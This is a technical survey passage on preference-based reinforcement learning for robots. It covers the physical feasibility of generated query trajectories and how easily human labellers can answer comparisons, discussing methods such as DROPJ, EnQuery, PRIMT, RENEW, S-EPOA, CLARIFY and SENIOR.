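A generated segment, unlike a recorded one, may show something no robot could do. Three properties of a generated segment are easy to confuse. A segment has high *likelihood* if it resembles the training data, so that a generative model gives it a high probability. It is *dynamically feasible* if, at every step, taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ can lead to $s_{t+1}$ under the environment's dynamics. It is *reachable* if it is dynamically feasible and the robot can also get to its first state from the robot's usual starting position.

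The table gives some examples for a robot arm:

| Clip | Resembles the data | Obeys the dynamics | Reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches over a table, as in many recordings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Swings in a wide circle that it has never tried | No | Yes | Yes |
| Passes through the table top | Yes | No | No |
| Starts inside a locked cabinet and moves around in it | No | Yes | No |

### An arm that passes through a table

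A generated movement can resemble the training data and still be physically impossible. Suppose a VAE has learned from two kinds of clip. In one, the gripper moves forward 10 cm above a table top, and in the other it moves forward 10 cm below, towards a shelf. For simplicity, let the latent space have two dimensions, with the two kinds of clip at $(1.5, 0)$ and $(-1.5, 0)$. To generate a movement between the two, a program decodes the midpoint, $(0, 0)$. If the decoder roughly averages the two movements, the gripper moves forward through the table top.

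The joint angles and speeds in this clip all lie within the recorded range, and each frame follows smoothly from the one before. The VAE's standard normal distribution gives the midpoint a density $e^{1.5^2/2} = 3.1$ times that of either recorded clip. A program that screened out strange clips by this density would rate the impossible movement above both real ones.

A segment decoder like the one in SEQUEL has no explicit rule about dynamics, but a simulator can check its output. If $f$ is the simulator's rule for computing the next state, the violation at step $t$ is

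$$g_t = \lVert \hat s_{t+1} - f(\hat s_t, \hat a_t) \rVert,$$

where the hats mark decoded states and actions. When the gripper meets the edge of the table, the simulator stops it. If the decoded gripper is 2 cm farther on in the next frame, its position adds 2 cm to the violation. Small decoding errors also produce violations, so the program needs some tolerance.

The program could instead keep only the decoded starting state and actions and let the simulator compute the rest. This makes every later step feasible, but the clip now shows an arm pushing against a table, which may be useless as a query. A label copied from an earlier pair may also no longer fit. The simulator doesn't check whether the starting state is reachable, since a program can usually start it in any state, including one inside a locked cabinet.

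### DROPJ: driving inside a world model

A world model enforces only the dynamics it has learned, and ReQueST's likelihood weight has the same limit.

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, replace ReQueST's labels on single steps with comparisons in a method called DROPJ, and also ask people to justify their choices. They tested it on a car-racing game like the one in the ReQueST experiments, where a car earns points for new track and loses them on the grass or kerb. DROPJ never trains on this score, which serves only to evaluate the result. The method has four steps:

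1. The program trains a world model on 600 recorded drives of 1,000 steps each, without rewards. A VAE reduces each image to 32 numbers. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, predicts the next 32 numbers from the current ones and the driver's action.
2. A person drives inside the world model with the arrow keys, while the decoder turns each predicted state into an image on the screen. Ten drives of about 30 seconds are enough, and they include deliberate trips onto the grass.
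3. The program cuts random pairs of 20-step clips from these drives. The person says whether each clip is safe and, if both are, which is better. The answers train a reward model.
4. The car drives on the actual track by planning in the world model. It tries 15 action sequences, each 15 steps long, and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. After carrying out the first four actions, it plans again.

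The justification changes the label the reward model learns from. If only the first clip is safe, the label is 1. If both are safe and the person prefers the first, it is 0.75. Two unsafe clips get 0.5, as do two equally good safe ones. With a label of 0.75, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the first clip's total reward is $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ higher than the second's. With a label of 1, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so training pushes the rewards of safe and unsafe clips farther apart than those of fast and slow safe clips.

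Kazantzidis and colleagues present a similar argument as a proof that the learned reward prioritises safety. The argument explains why the reward model should tend to prioritise safety, but it doesn't rule out a model that scores some unsafe clips too highly.

### What the driver and the justifications achieved

The human driver replaces ReQueST's search, which took more than three minutes to create each 50-step clip in these tests. ReQueST's best model needed 75 clips, so the person spent about four hours waiting. Driving took five minutes and produced more varied clips. To test this change alone, the team gave clips from the human drives the same kind of labels that ReQueST uses. The resulting car scored higher on average than ReQueST's, although the difference between the best models was only weakly significant ($p = 0.06$).

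Replacing those labels with preferences gave better scores for the same amount of human time. Adding justifications made the car safer, in that it spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on plain preferences. However, it earned fewer points than the best of those cars, partly because it slowed down for bends. Answers took 7.9 seconds on average with justifications and 7.1 without. The significance tests used ten drives by the best model of each kind, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs. A second labeller's answers, though, produced a car with a similar score that stayed off the grass entirely.

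Mistakes about safety did far more damage than other mistakes. The car still drove well after the researchers corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe, but its performance collapsed when about 15% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong.

In a harder version of the game, with potholes and other cars, the person names the most serious hazard in each pair, and each hazard has its own weight. Reducing the pothole weight from 1 to 0.95 kept the car on the road almost all the time, but the car hit more potholes. The weights were harder to set with other cars present. A lower weight on collisions also led to more pothole hits, because crashes pushed the car into potholes.

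The car trained with justifications did only slightly worse when its world model had learned from just 25 recorded drives, even though that model could barely produce a bend in the road. With ten drives, the car could hardly plan at all. One likely reason it tolerated the 25-drive model is that it starts a new plan from a real image every four steps, so the model's errors have little time to build up.

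Errors are more of a problem in the clips that people compare. The two labellers both skipped 172 of 600 pairs, for reasons including ambiguity and *hallucinations*, frames in which the world model produced something that made no sense. The harder game needed two to three times as many queries, partly because hallucinations made the labeller skip more of them. Skipping a pair keeps a misleading answer out of the reward model but does not fix the world model's error.

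### EnQuery: several policies for one task

When a policy runs in a simulator, the simulator computes every state, so the clip follows the simulator's dynamics and every state in it is reachable from the policy's starting position. The difficulty is getting enough variety, because many robot policies are deterministic. Given the same start, goal and obstacles, such a policy takes the same route every time, so a person has no differing routes to compare.

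EnQuery, the method that de Heuvel, Seiler and Bennewitz (2024) describe in *EnQuery*, trains four policies to take different routes. A mobile robot has to reach a goal without hitting a person or any obstacles. All four policies start as copies of one trained policy and receive the same reward, but the training loss of policy $i$ has an extra term:

$$\mathcal L_i = -c \left(\frac{d}{8} + \frac14\right) \sum_{j \neq i} \lVert a_i - a_j \rVert^2.$$

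Here $a_i$ is the policy's action (a forward speed and a turning rate), $d$ is the distance to the goal in metres, and $c$ is a constant. The loss falls as the four policies' actions become more different. The factor in brackets is 1 at 6 metres from the goal and 0.3 at 0.4 metres, where the robot counts as having arrived. The routes can therefore spread out early and converge at the goal. This term led some policies to drive in loops, so the reward also penalises routes that cross themselves.

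For each query, the program runs all four policies on the same task, discards any route that collides or crosses itself, and picks two of the rest at random. The two clips differ only in the robot's behaviour. In the baseline, the program compares four-second segments that a single policy produced in different scenes, so the clips may also differ in their obstacles and goals.

A scripted teacher answered every query, always preferring the route that stayed farther from the person at its closest point. The table shows how policies behaved after training on the answers, averaged over ten repetitions:

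| Method | Answers | Closest distance to the person | Reached the goal | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 0 | 1.2 m | 94.0% | 0% |
| EnQuery | 15 | 3.2 m | 89.8% | 6.8% |
| Baseline | 15 | 2.5 m | 93.9% | 2.4% |
| EnQuery | 60 | 2.1 m | 92.4% | 3.7% |
| Baseline | 60 | 2.7 m | 86.8% | 9.6% |

With 15 answers, EnQuery kept the robot farthest from the person. With 60, the baseline did better than EnQuery, which did worse than it had with 15. Reward model accuracy followed a similar pattern, with the baseline ahead from 18 answers onwards. Comparisons among only four policies may be too similar for further answers to help, but the experiments did not test this.

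The filter also discards clips in which the robot drives into an obstacle, which is bad behaviour but physically possible. The answers therefore can't teach the reward model that hitting obstacles is bad. To discourage collisions, EnQuery relies on the original navigation reward, which has a weight of 0.94 in the final reward, compared with 0.06 for the learned preference.

### Trajectories from language models

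*Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes RL-SaLLM-F, which uses a language model to generate trajectories without a learned space of segments. The program converts clips of simulated arm tasks into lists of coordinates for the gripper, the object and the target. It prompts GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, to choose the better of two clips from these lists, then repeats the prompt with the order swapped. It keeps the label only if both answers favour the same clip, and on four tasks it discarded 34% to 38% of the pairs.

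Next, the language model writes an improved version of the preferred clip, starting from the same state. The program checks the new version's length and format, then adds both clips to the training data as a synthetic pair, with the new version labelled as better. Neither a person nor the language model checks this label.

Tu and colleagues argue that these imagined trajectories need not be physically possible, because they serve only to train a reward model that scores each state separately. This is partly right. If an imagined gripper jumps 30 cm to a button in one step, both positions are possible even though the jump is not, so the reward model can correctly learn that being at the button is good. The argument fails if the reward depends on speed or force, since the jump implies a speed no robot could reach. It is also weaker if the imagined states are themselves impossible, such as a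 gripper inside a table.

With a budget of 2,000 queries, RL-SaLLM-F roughly matched PEBBLE with a scripted teacher across eight tasks, although it learned more slowly on some. This is a good result given that its labels, from GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the scripted teacher's only 65% to 72% of the time on the four tasks where accuracy was measured. Without the imagined trajectories, success rates fell sharply. Training on imagined trajectories alone progressed quickly at first but often became unstable later.

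*PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write programs instead of coordinates. The model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, plans a task in steps and turns each step into code. Running the code with different starting positions and settings produces varied trajectories. If the code controls the simulated robot, the simulator rules out impossible movements, but code that only computed positions would not have this protection. PRIMT compares these trajectories with the robot's own behaviour instead of automatically treating them as good. The labels for these comparisons combine a language model's assessment of the numerical data with a vision-language model's assessment of selected frames.

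PRIMT also makes *counterfactual* trajectories, which show how a good clip might have gone worse. When one clip is clearly preferred, the language model picks an important step in it and alters that step slightly, for example by delaying the gripper. It may also smooth the two or three steps on either side, but it leaves the rest unchanged. PRIMT rejects large changes and keeps the new clip only if the language model judges it worse than the original.

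Limiting the size of an edit does not guarantee that the trajectory stays physically possible. Suppose a robot grips a cup and lifts it, and a small edit delays the grip until the hand has already begun to rise. In reality the cup would stay on the table, but the later steps, which the edit left unchanged, still show it rising.

The edit does show which step should lose reward. If $r^*_t$ is the predicted reward in the original clip and $r^{cf}_t$ is the reward in the altered one, each edited step adds

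$$\log\left(1 + \exp(r^{cf}_t - r^*_t)\right)$$

to the loss. Rewards of 0.6 for the original and 0.2 for the altered step add 0.51, while the reverse adds 0.91. At the other steps, the loss is the squared difference between the two rewards. Because the formula scores each state separately, this difference is already zero wherever the states are identical, so the second part can affect only steps that the smoothing has changed.

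On eight simulated tasks, PRIMT learned better policies than the other methods that took their labels from such models, including RL-SaLLM-F. It was competitive with a scripted teacher and beat it on two tasks. The program-based trajectories mainly sped up early learning, while the counterfactuals raised final performance. RL-SaLLM-F learned slowly at first on three tasks with many state and action dimensions, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its assumption that a generated trajectory is always the better one. A real robot arm also lifted and stacked blocks using PRIMT, but people did not label pairs for either method.

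### Which is better, and which could happen?

A person can prefer a trajectory that is physically impossible. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of two imagined routes through a maze with the same start and goal. One takes seven steps along the corridors, and the other takes three because the world model lets the agent pass through a wall. Someone asked which route is better may well choose the shorter one, but would choose the longer one if asked which is more realistic.

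The first answer can make the problem worse if the policy trains in the same world model. A reward that favours the short route encourages the policy to plan a path through the wall, which then fails in the real maze. This is *model exploitation*, in which a policy earns a high predicted reward by taking advantage of the model's errors.

RENEW uses answers about realism to correct the world model itself. It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula, but replaces a segment's total reward with its log-likelihood under the model:

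$$\ell(\sigma) = \sum_t \log \hat T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Here $\hat T$ is the probability the world model assigns to the next state. The formula now predicts which segment a person will call more realistic.

For a single step, the formula reduces to a ratio of probabilities. Suppose an agent walks towards a wall, and the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to passing through it and 0.3 to staying put. The predicted chance that a person calls staying put more realistic is $0.3/(0.3+0.6) = 0.33$. If the person chooses it, the loss is $-\ln 0.33 = 1.1$, and the update makes staying put more probable relative to passing through. But an answer only ranks the two outcomes, so if both are wrong, it does not identify the right one.

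RENEW trains an ensemble of three world models and favours starting states where their predictions disagree, so that answers aren't wasted on steps the model already predicts well. It generates possible next states, collects answers, retrains the models and repeats. The experiments compare single steps rather than whole trajectories, and a scripted teacher chooses the outcome closer to the true next state.

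In a 10 × 10 maze, 1,600 answers raised the share of steps that a partly trained model predicted correctly from 87.6% to 97.2%. Randomly chosen queries raised it to 93.2%. The remaining errors still matter for long clips. If they were independent and evenly spread, a 20-step clip would be free of errors 57% of the time ($0.972^{20}$), up from 7% before the repair.

Learning a world model entirely from such answers is impractical. Reaching an error comparable to that from 1,000 observed steps took about a million answers, or more than 1,100 hours at four seconds each. RENEW also lost its advantage in two tasks with continuous states, where random queries gave lower errors in the main setting. Two predicted positions that differ by a millimetre are harder to rank than two different squares in a maze, which is a serious limitation for robotics. The tests also measured only prediction errors,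 not whether a policy stopped exploiting them.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues target only gross violations, such as objects passing through walls, which people recognise without training. But people can't tell from watching a robot arm lift a heavy box whether its motors are strong enough. When errors are visible, labellers could judge both preference and physical plausibility from the same clip. A DROPJ labeller who skips a hallucinated pair has already noticed something impossible, and recording which clip contained the error would provide training data for the world model.

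## Whether people can answer the query

A physically possible clip is still wasted if the person watching it cannot answer the query. Researchers met this problem long before they trained robots on preferences. Fitting a small neural network to a fixed set of examples can be computationally intractable, but a program can avoid much of the difficulty if it can also make up inputs and request their labels. Baum and Lang, in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, report that this approach worked on functions far more complicated than the theory covered. A mathematical function can label any input, but when the same two researchers had people label handwritten characters synthesised by a program in 1992, people could not classify many of them. A person may see neither digit in a shape halfway between a 3 and an 8.

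### What a person needs in order to answer

To answer a query, a person must recognise what each clip shows, see how the clips differ, and have a stable preference about that difference.

Generated clips are the most likely to be unrecognisable, like the hallucinated frames that led people to skip pairs from the car-racing world model.

People may be unable to see a difference because it is small, as between reaches at 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, or because the video doesn't show it, as with joint torques. They don't always notice that they are missing something. In Li and colleagues' football example, someone who overlooks the ball may still answer confidently, judging only by how the robot moves.

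People can also see a difference between two clips without preferring either one. A robot lying still looks very different from one flailing on its back, but neither is walking, so the same person might choose differently tomorrow. Info-Synth's response model allows for such inconsistent answers when clips are far apart.

These failures show up differently in the responses. A person who can't make sense of a clip will usually skip the pair. Someone with no preference may declare a tie or guess, and the guesses will conflict when the same pair comes up again. But a person who overlooks the ball may give the same wrong answer every time, so repeating the query won't expose the mistake.

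### Why uncertain pairs are often hard

A program learns most from an answer it can't predict, and it often can't predict the answer because the two clips are about equally good. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *S-EPOA*, derive an approximate formula for this effect in ensembles. They assume that each reward network estimates a segment's total reward with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation $c$. If the true totals differ by $\Delta$, the variance of the networks' predicted preferences is roughly

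$$\mu(1-\mu)\left(1-\frac{1}{t}\right), \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/t}}, \qquad t = \sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{4}c^2}.$$

With $c = 1$, the variance is 0.063 for two segments of equal value, 0.038 when their values differ by 2, and 0.011 when they differ by 4. A program that picks the pair with the highest variance will therefore tend to pick segments of nearly equal value.

Mu and colleagues also compared their own answers with the benchmark's true reward, using 60 queries for each size of difference. Their answers matched the true reward less often as the difference shrank. The researchers were familiar with the tasks and followed written instructions, such as choosing the faster Cheetah, so people without that preparation might do worse.

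The formula assumes that the networks are equally accurate on every clip, but they may disagree most about unfamiliar behaviour, whatever its value. Clips with similar rewards can also look very different. Among the walking robot's six clips, the networks disagreed most about hopping on one leg and shuffling on its knees, whose average predicted rewards were 1.3 and 1.5. A person could easily tell those clips apart but might still find it hard to choose between them.

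### Counting the person's uncertainty

Bıyık and colleagues proposed information gain to favour queries that the program can't predict but the person can answer easily. They also tested an "About Equal" button, which needs a model of when people would press it. With $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the rewards of the two clips and $\delta$ for the smallest difference a person perceives, the probability of choosing the first clip is

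$$P_1 = \frac{1}{1+\exp(\delta + R_2 - R_1)}.$$

The formula for $P_2$ swaps the two rewards, and the remaining probability goes to "About Equal". With $\delta = 1$, two equally good clips get that answer 46% of the time. If the first clip's reward is higher by 2, the person chooses it 73% of the time, presses "About Equal" 22% of the time and wrongly chooses the second clip 5% of the time. In the simulations, adding the "About Equal" button consistently reduced wrong answers. Information gain also led to fewer wrong answers than volume removal, especially among the early queries.

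The user study had 15 participants for two simulated tasks, driving and tossing an object into a basket, and 12 for a reaching task with a Fetch robot. Participants first ranked the features of the task to help them answer consistently. Each then answered 30 queries, 15 from each method in random order, and rated how easy each one was on a seven-point scale. The queries had no "About Equal" button.

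Participants rated the information-gain queries as easier on all three tasks ($p < 0.005$). On the two simulated tasks, they also reported significantly fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart. Afterwards, they compared behaviour optimised for each learned reward and significantly preferred the behaviour from information gain. This last test matters most because easy questions are useful only if they lead to the right reward, but the Fetch experiment did not include it.

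Information gain can still favour hard pairs when the reward model is wrong. Suppose two networks give the first clip a 0.95 chance of winning and two give it 0.05, but the person finds the clips equally good. All four networks wrongly predict a clear preference, and the score is 0.71 bits, as high as for a pair the person could answer easily. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach depends on an accurate model of the person. That model also has no information about which differences the person can see, so it would predict an easy choice between two clips that look identical but differ greatly in torque.

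They also propose an extra cost that favours pairs in which one feature differs much more than any other. If $\Psi_1$ is the largest difference in a feature between the two clips and $\Psi_2$ the next largest, the cost is

$$\varepsilon - |\Psi_1| + |\Psi_2|,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a constant. For the delivery robot, a pair that differs by 1.0 in distance and 1.0 in speed costs $\varepsilon$, while one that differs by 1.0 in distance and 0.1 in speed costs $\varepsilon - 0.9$. The second pair should be easier to judge, and the answer would also show which feature the person cares about. The experiments with this cost used simulated people, so they don't show whether real people find such pairs easier.

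### Comparing different skills

S-EPOA, the method of Mu and colleagues, makes clips easier to tell apart by training the agent to behave in distinct ways. The policy receives a *skill*, a vector $z$ of ten numbers, along with the state. Before any human answers, the agent practises with randomly chosen skills and earns the reward

$$r = \log q(s \mid z) - \log p(s).$$

Here $p(s)$ is how often the agent visits state $s$ overall, and $q(s \mid z)$ estimates how often it visits $s$ when using skill $z$. The reward is high in states that are common for the current skill but rare otherwise, so different skills come to produce different behaviour.

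Once people start answering, a small network learns to predict the total reward $R(z)$ that each skill earns under the current reward model. The program scores a pair of segments from skills $z_0$ and $z_1$ by

$$I = \big(1 + |R(z_0) - R(z_1)|\big)\big(1 + \mathrm{Var}[P]\big),$$

after scaling both the difference and the variance to lie between 0 and 1. For example, a program might be choosing among these pairs for a four-legged robot:

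| Pair | Skill difference | Disagreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trot and a slightly faster trot | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.05 × 2.00 = 2.10 |
| A trot and a shuffle | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.70 × 1.50 = **2.55** |
| A trot and lying on its back | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 × 1.00 = 2.00 |

Disagreement alone would select the two trots, which a person might struggle to tell apart. S-EPOA instead selects the trot and the shuffle, although the networks disagree half as much about that pair. It also ranks the pair of the trot and lying on the back last, because the reward model can already predict which one a person would prefer.

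The skill difference is a difference in predicted reward, so it is only an indirect sign of how different the clips look. It is also unreliable at the start, when the reward model has been trained on few answers.

In the main tests, a scripted teacher guessed whenever the trajectories behind the two clips had nearly equal total rewards. For a running Walker, this teacher could tell the clips apart in 46% of queries with S-EPOA, compared with 24% with disagreement. For Cheetah, the shares were 48% and 33%. For Quadruped, S-EPOA's share was only two or three percentage points higher. Some increase is expected because the teacher and the score both measure distinguishability by differences in reward. Mu and colleagues also labelled clips themselves, giving 20 answers in each of three runs per method. Their answers matched the true reward more often on S-EPOA's queries than on those from three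 other methods.

S-EPOA learned better policies than the other methods on most tasks, but clearer queries account for only part of the gain. Pretraining on skills helped a great deal, even when the program then selected queries by disagreement. That pretraining lasted 500,000 to a million steps, compared with 9,000 for PEBBLE. S-EPOA also learned faster than the other methods when the teacher never made a mistake, which suggests that varied behaviour makes queries more informative as well as easier to answer.

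### Learning from skipped questions

*CLARIFY*, a later method from the same group, works with a fixed dataset, so the agent can't practise new skills. It learns which pairs are hard to compare from the pairs that people skip. Most methods discard these, but CLARIFY uses them to train a 16-dimensional latent space.

One part of the objective pulls the two segments of a skipped pair together and pushes those of a clearly answered pair apart:

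$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{amb}} = \mathbb E_{\text{skipped}}\lVert z_0 - z_1\rVert - \mathbb E_{\text{answered}}\lVert z_0 - z_1\rVert.$$

On its own, this could map many segments to the same point, and it ignores which segment won. A second part therefore combines two answered queries. With $z_+$ and $z_-$ for the winner and loser of one, and $z'_+$ and $z'_-$ for those of the other, it minimises the average of

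$$\lVert z_+ - z'_+\rVert + \lVert z_- - z'_-\rVert - \lVert z_+ - z'_-\rVert - \lVert z'_+ - z_-\rVert.$$

This moves the representations of preferred trajectories closer together, and does the same for rejected ones. A hundred clear answers can be paired in 4,950 ways, which helps when answers are scarce. However, a stumble that was preferred to a fall counts as a preferred trajectory, even if it is worse than one rejected in another comparison.

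For each latent distance, the program uses past answers to estimate the share $\rho$ of pairs that people could answer. It then favours distances with a high share when choosing queries. Each distance's weight is the average of two terms, one proportional to $\max(0, 2\rho - 1)$ and the other to $\rho/(1-\rho)$. If people could answer 30% of pairs at a short distance, 60% at a medium distance and 90% at a long one, the weights are 0.02, 0.17 and 0.81. Among the pairs that remain, the program picks those on which the reward networks' predictions differ most.

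The main experiments used a scripted teacher that skipped a pair of segments if their total rewards differed by less than half an average segment's reward. The table compares CLARIFY with a plain reward model and with OPRL, an earlier method that selects queries by disagreement. The last column gives success rates for the three robot-arm tasks and a score for Walker, in the same order as the methods.

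| Task | Clear queries, plain | Clear queries, OPRL | Clear queries, CLARIFY | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a dial | 47% | 32% | 76% | 14%, 57%, 78% |
| Hammering a nail | 50% | 13% | 63% | 0.1%, 15%, 27% |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 37% | 26% | 69% | 23%, 61%, 68% |
| Walker, walking | 36% | 16% | 47% | 323, 646, 796 |

CLARIFY had the highest average result on each of the nine tasks tested, though some of its leads were small compared with the variation between runs. With a teacher that skipped more pairs, it led on eight of the nine. An agent trained on the true reward did much better than CLARIFY at hammering, with a success rate of 72%.

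The table is also a reason not to judge queries by clarity alone. OPRL's queries were the least clear on every task, yet its policies were better than those of the plain reward model. OPRL also averages several reward networks, which may explain part of its advantage. This teacher skips hard pairs instead of guessing, so those pairs use up queries but don't add wrong labels.

The researchers again did the labelling, with 100 queries in each of three runs for Walker. They could answer 63% of CLARIFY's queries, and 87% of those answers matched the true reward. For OPRL, the figures were 53% and 67%. The resulting policies scored 421 with CLARIFY and 266 with OPRL. The instructions listed standing, speed and posture in order of importance, following the parts of the benchmark's reward. The result is therefore good evidence that CLARIFY finds pairs to which people can apply a known rule, but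 weaker evidence about pairs where they have to form their own preference.

### Choosing clips with visible motion

*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) estimates visibility directly from the movement, without a learned latent space. It uses one filter for clips in which a robot arm barely moves, which give a person little to judge, and another for pairs of clips that show nearly the same reach, which are hard to compare.

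The first filter measures how tightly the gripper's positions cluster within each clip. It estimates the density at each position, which is high if the gripper stays near one spot. SENIOR adds up these densities over both clips and keeps the 30% of pairs with the lowest totals. For each clip in the remaining pairs, it finds a unit vector along the line on which the gripper's positions vary most. It selects the pairs whose two vectors, $v_0$ and $v_1$, have the lowest dot product $v_0 \cdot v_1$.

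This calculation ignores the order of the positions. A push and a pull along the same line have the same main axis, so the program can treat them as similar, although a person would see at once that they are opposites. The filter also can't detect whether the gripper touched a glass, because the gripper's path is almost the same either way.

SENIOR also rewards the agent for visiting states that are common in the preference data but that it has rarely explored. On six simulated arm tasks, adding both parts raised the average success rate from 53% to 86% for PEBBLE and from 54% to 97% for MRN, a stronger method. Either part alone also improved on MRN.

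A scripted teacher that never made mistakes gave all the answers. It could compare two nearly identical reaches as easily as a push and a sweep, so fewer human errors can't explain SENIOR's gains. The selected clips may instead cover more useful behaviour. Ni and colleagues ran the trained policies on a real arm, where SENIOR opened a box in 90% of 20 trials and the best competing method did so in 55%. Those policies were also trained on scripted answers, so the experiment tests how well they transfer to a real robot, not whether people find the queries easy.

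### What happens when errors depend on the clips

If people make most of their mistakes on similar clips, a test that flips labels at random will misjudge the damage. Li and colleagues start from a scripted teacher and give each pair its own probability of a wrong label. In one version, this probability falls with the squared distance between the two segments:

$$N(\sigma^1, \sigma^2) = \min\left(1,\; \frac{1}{\lVert \sigma^1 - \sigma^2\rVert^2}\right).$$

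Another version measures distance between the latent vectors from a VAE. Others concentrate errors on pairs with very different torques, or on pairs that the reward model gives nearly equal rewards. Hybrids combine two of these rules. All the noise is simulated, and the experiments don't test whether people's mistakes follow these patterns.

The main tests used RIME, a method designed to find wrong labels. It trusts a label that is close to the reward model's prediction and reverses one that is far from it. The table shows RIME's average final scores over five runs when 30% of labels were wrong:

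| Pairs with wrong labels | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Similar in states and actions | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Close in the VAE's latent space | 663 | 369 | 230 |
| Nearly equal in predicted reward | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Close in both latent space and predicted reward | 267 | 433 | 150 |

On Cheetah and Quadruped, every pattern lowered the score more than random errors did, but on Walker most patterns lowered it less. The standard deviations range from 57 to 228 points, so many of these differences could be due to chance. Across all four error rates, from 10% to 40%, errors on pairs close in the latent space gave lower scores than random errors in 8 of 12 cases.

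RIME's rule helps explain why errors on close pairs are hard to find. If the reward model predicts a 98% chance that the first clip wins, a correct label has a loss of 0.02 and a wrong one has a loss of 3.9, so the wrong label is easy to detect. At 55%, the losses are 0.60 and 0.80, which are too close for RIME to distinguish the labels reliably.

RIME is the only one of the four methods tested that has a filter for wrong labels, but at least one other method outperformed it in 94% of the settings on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. SURF was often the worst. Li and colleagues suggest that its pseudo-labels multiply the teacher's mistakes. RUNE, which rewards the agent for exploring where its reward networks disagree, tended to be the most stable.

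A mistake on two similar clips may also do little harm, because if their rewards are almost the same, it hardly matters which one the model ranks higher. In a pole-balancing task, a small vision-language model gave wrong labels 46% of the time, mostly on similar images, and the agent still learned. Its final score was −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of errors was spread at random (scores closer to zero are better). However, in a robot football task, the same model was wrong about as often, and the agent failed.

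When two segments are close in a VAE's latent space, it is less certain that confusing them is harmless. If a segment in which a glass is touched lies close to one with a near miss, reversing the label trains the reward model to favor breaking things. Li and colleagues give a similar reason for the greater damage they attribute to latent-distance errors, which is that segments close in latent space need not have similar rewards.

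### How easy a question should be

One objection to seeking easy queries is that the reward model may already predict the answers correctly. Most people prefer a trot to lying on the back, and a reward model will learn this early. If the program selects only such pairs, it will use up its query budget confirming those predictions. But a hard pair teaches the model nothing if the person guesses, and a wrong guess can make the model worse.

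The three pairs for the four-legged robot show how these effects trade off. The table adds invented figures for the reward model's belief that the person prefers the first trot and for how often the person answers correctly:

| The trot compared with | Model's belief | Correct answers | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slightly faster trot | 0.50 | 55% | 0.007 bits |
| A shuffle | 0.80 | 95% | 0.49 bits |
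| Lying on its back | 0.99 | 99% | 0.06 bits |

An answer about the two trots provides almost no information, even though the model assigns each an equal probability of being better. The obvious comparison provides about eight times as much information, and the shuffle provides about eight times as much as the obvious comparison.

A program that assumed 95% accuracy on every pair would calculate an expected information gain of 0.71 bits for the two trots and select them. After the person answered, it would also raise the probability it assigns to their choice being correct from 50% to 95%, even though that choice would be wrong 45% of the time. Both problems arise because the answer is unreliable and the program doesn't allow for that.

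Experiments give some support to both sides. *CLARIFY* reports a test of choosing only pairs at the distances most likely to be clear, instead of sampling more broadly. Success fell from 78% to 61% on the dial-turning task and from 68% to 49% on the sweeping task, probably because the selected queries were too similar. However, when Ni and colleagues made 10% of the answers wrong, success dropped sharply for both SENIOR's selection rule and QPA. They didn't concentrate those errors on hard pairs, so the test shows that wrong answers can be harmful, but not that hard pairs are the main source of the harm.

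The balance also depends on how a person may respond to a hard pair. PEBBLE, for instance, performs better with skips and ties than with wrong answers. A "can't tell" button replaces some wrong answers with skips, which waste only a few seconds and which CLARIFY can learn from, so a program can show some hard pairs with less risk. The button doesn't help when a person overlooks a detail and answers confidently, as might happen with the ball in the football clip or a light touch on the glass.
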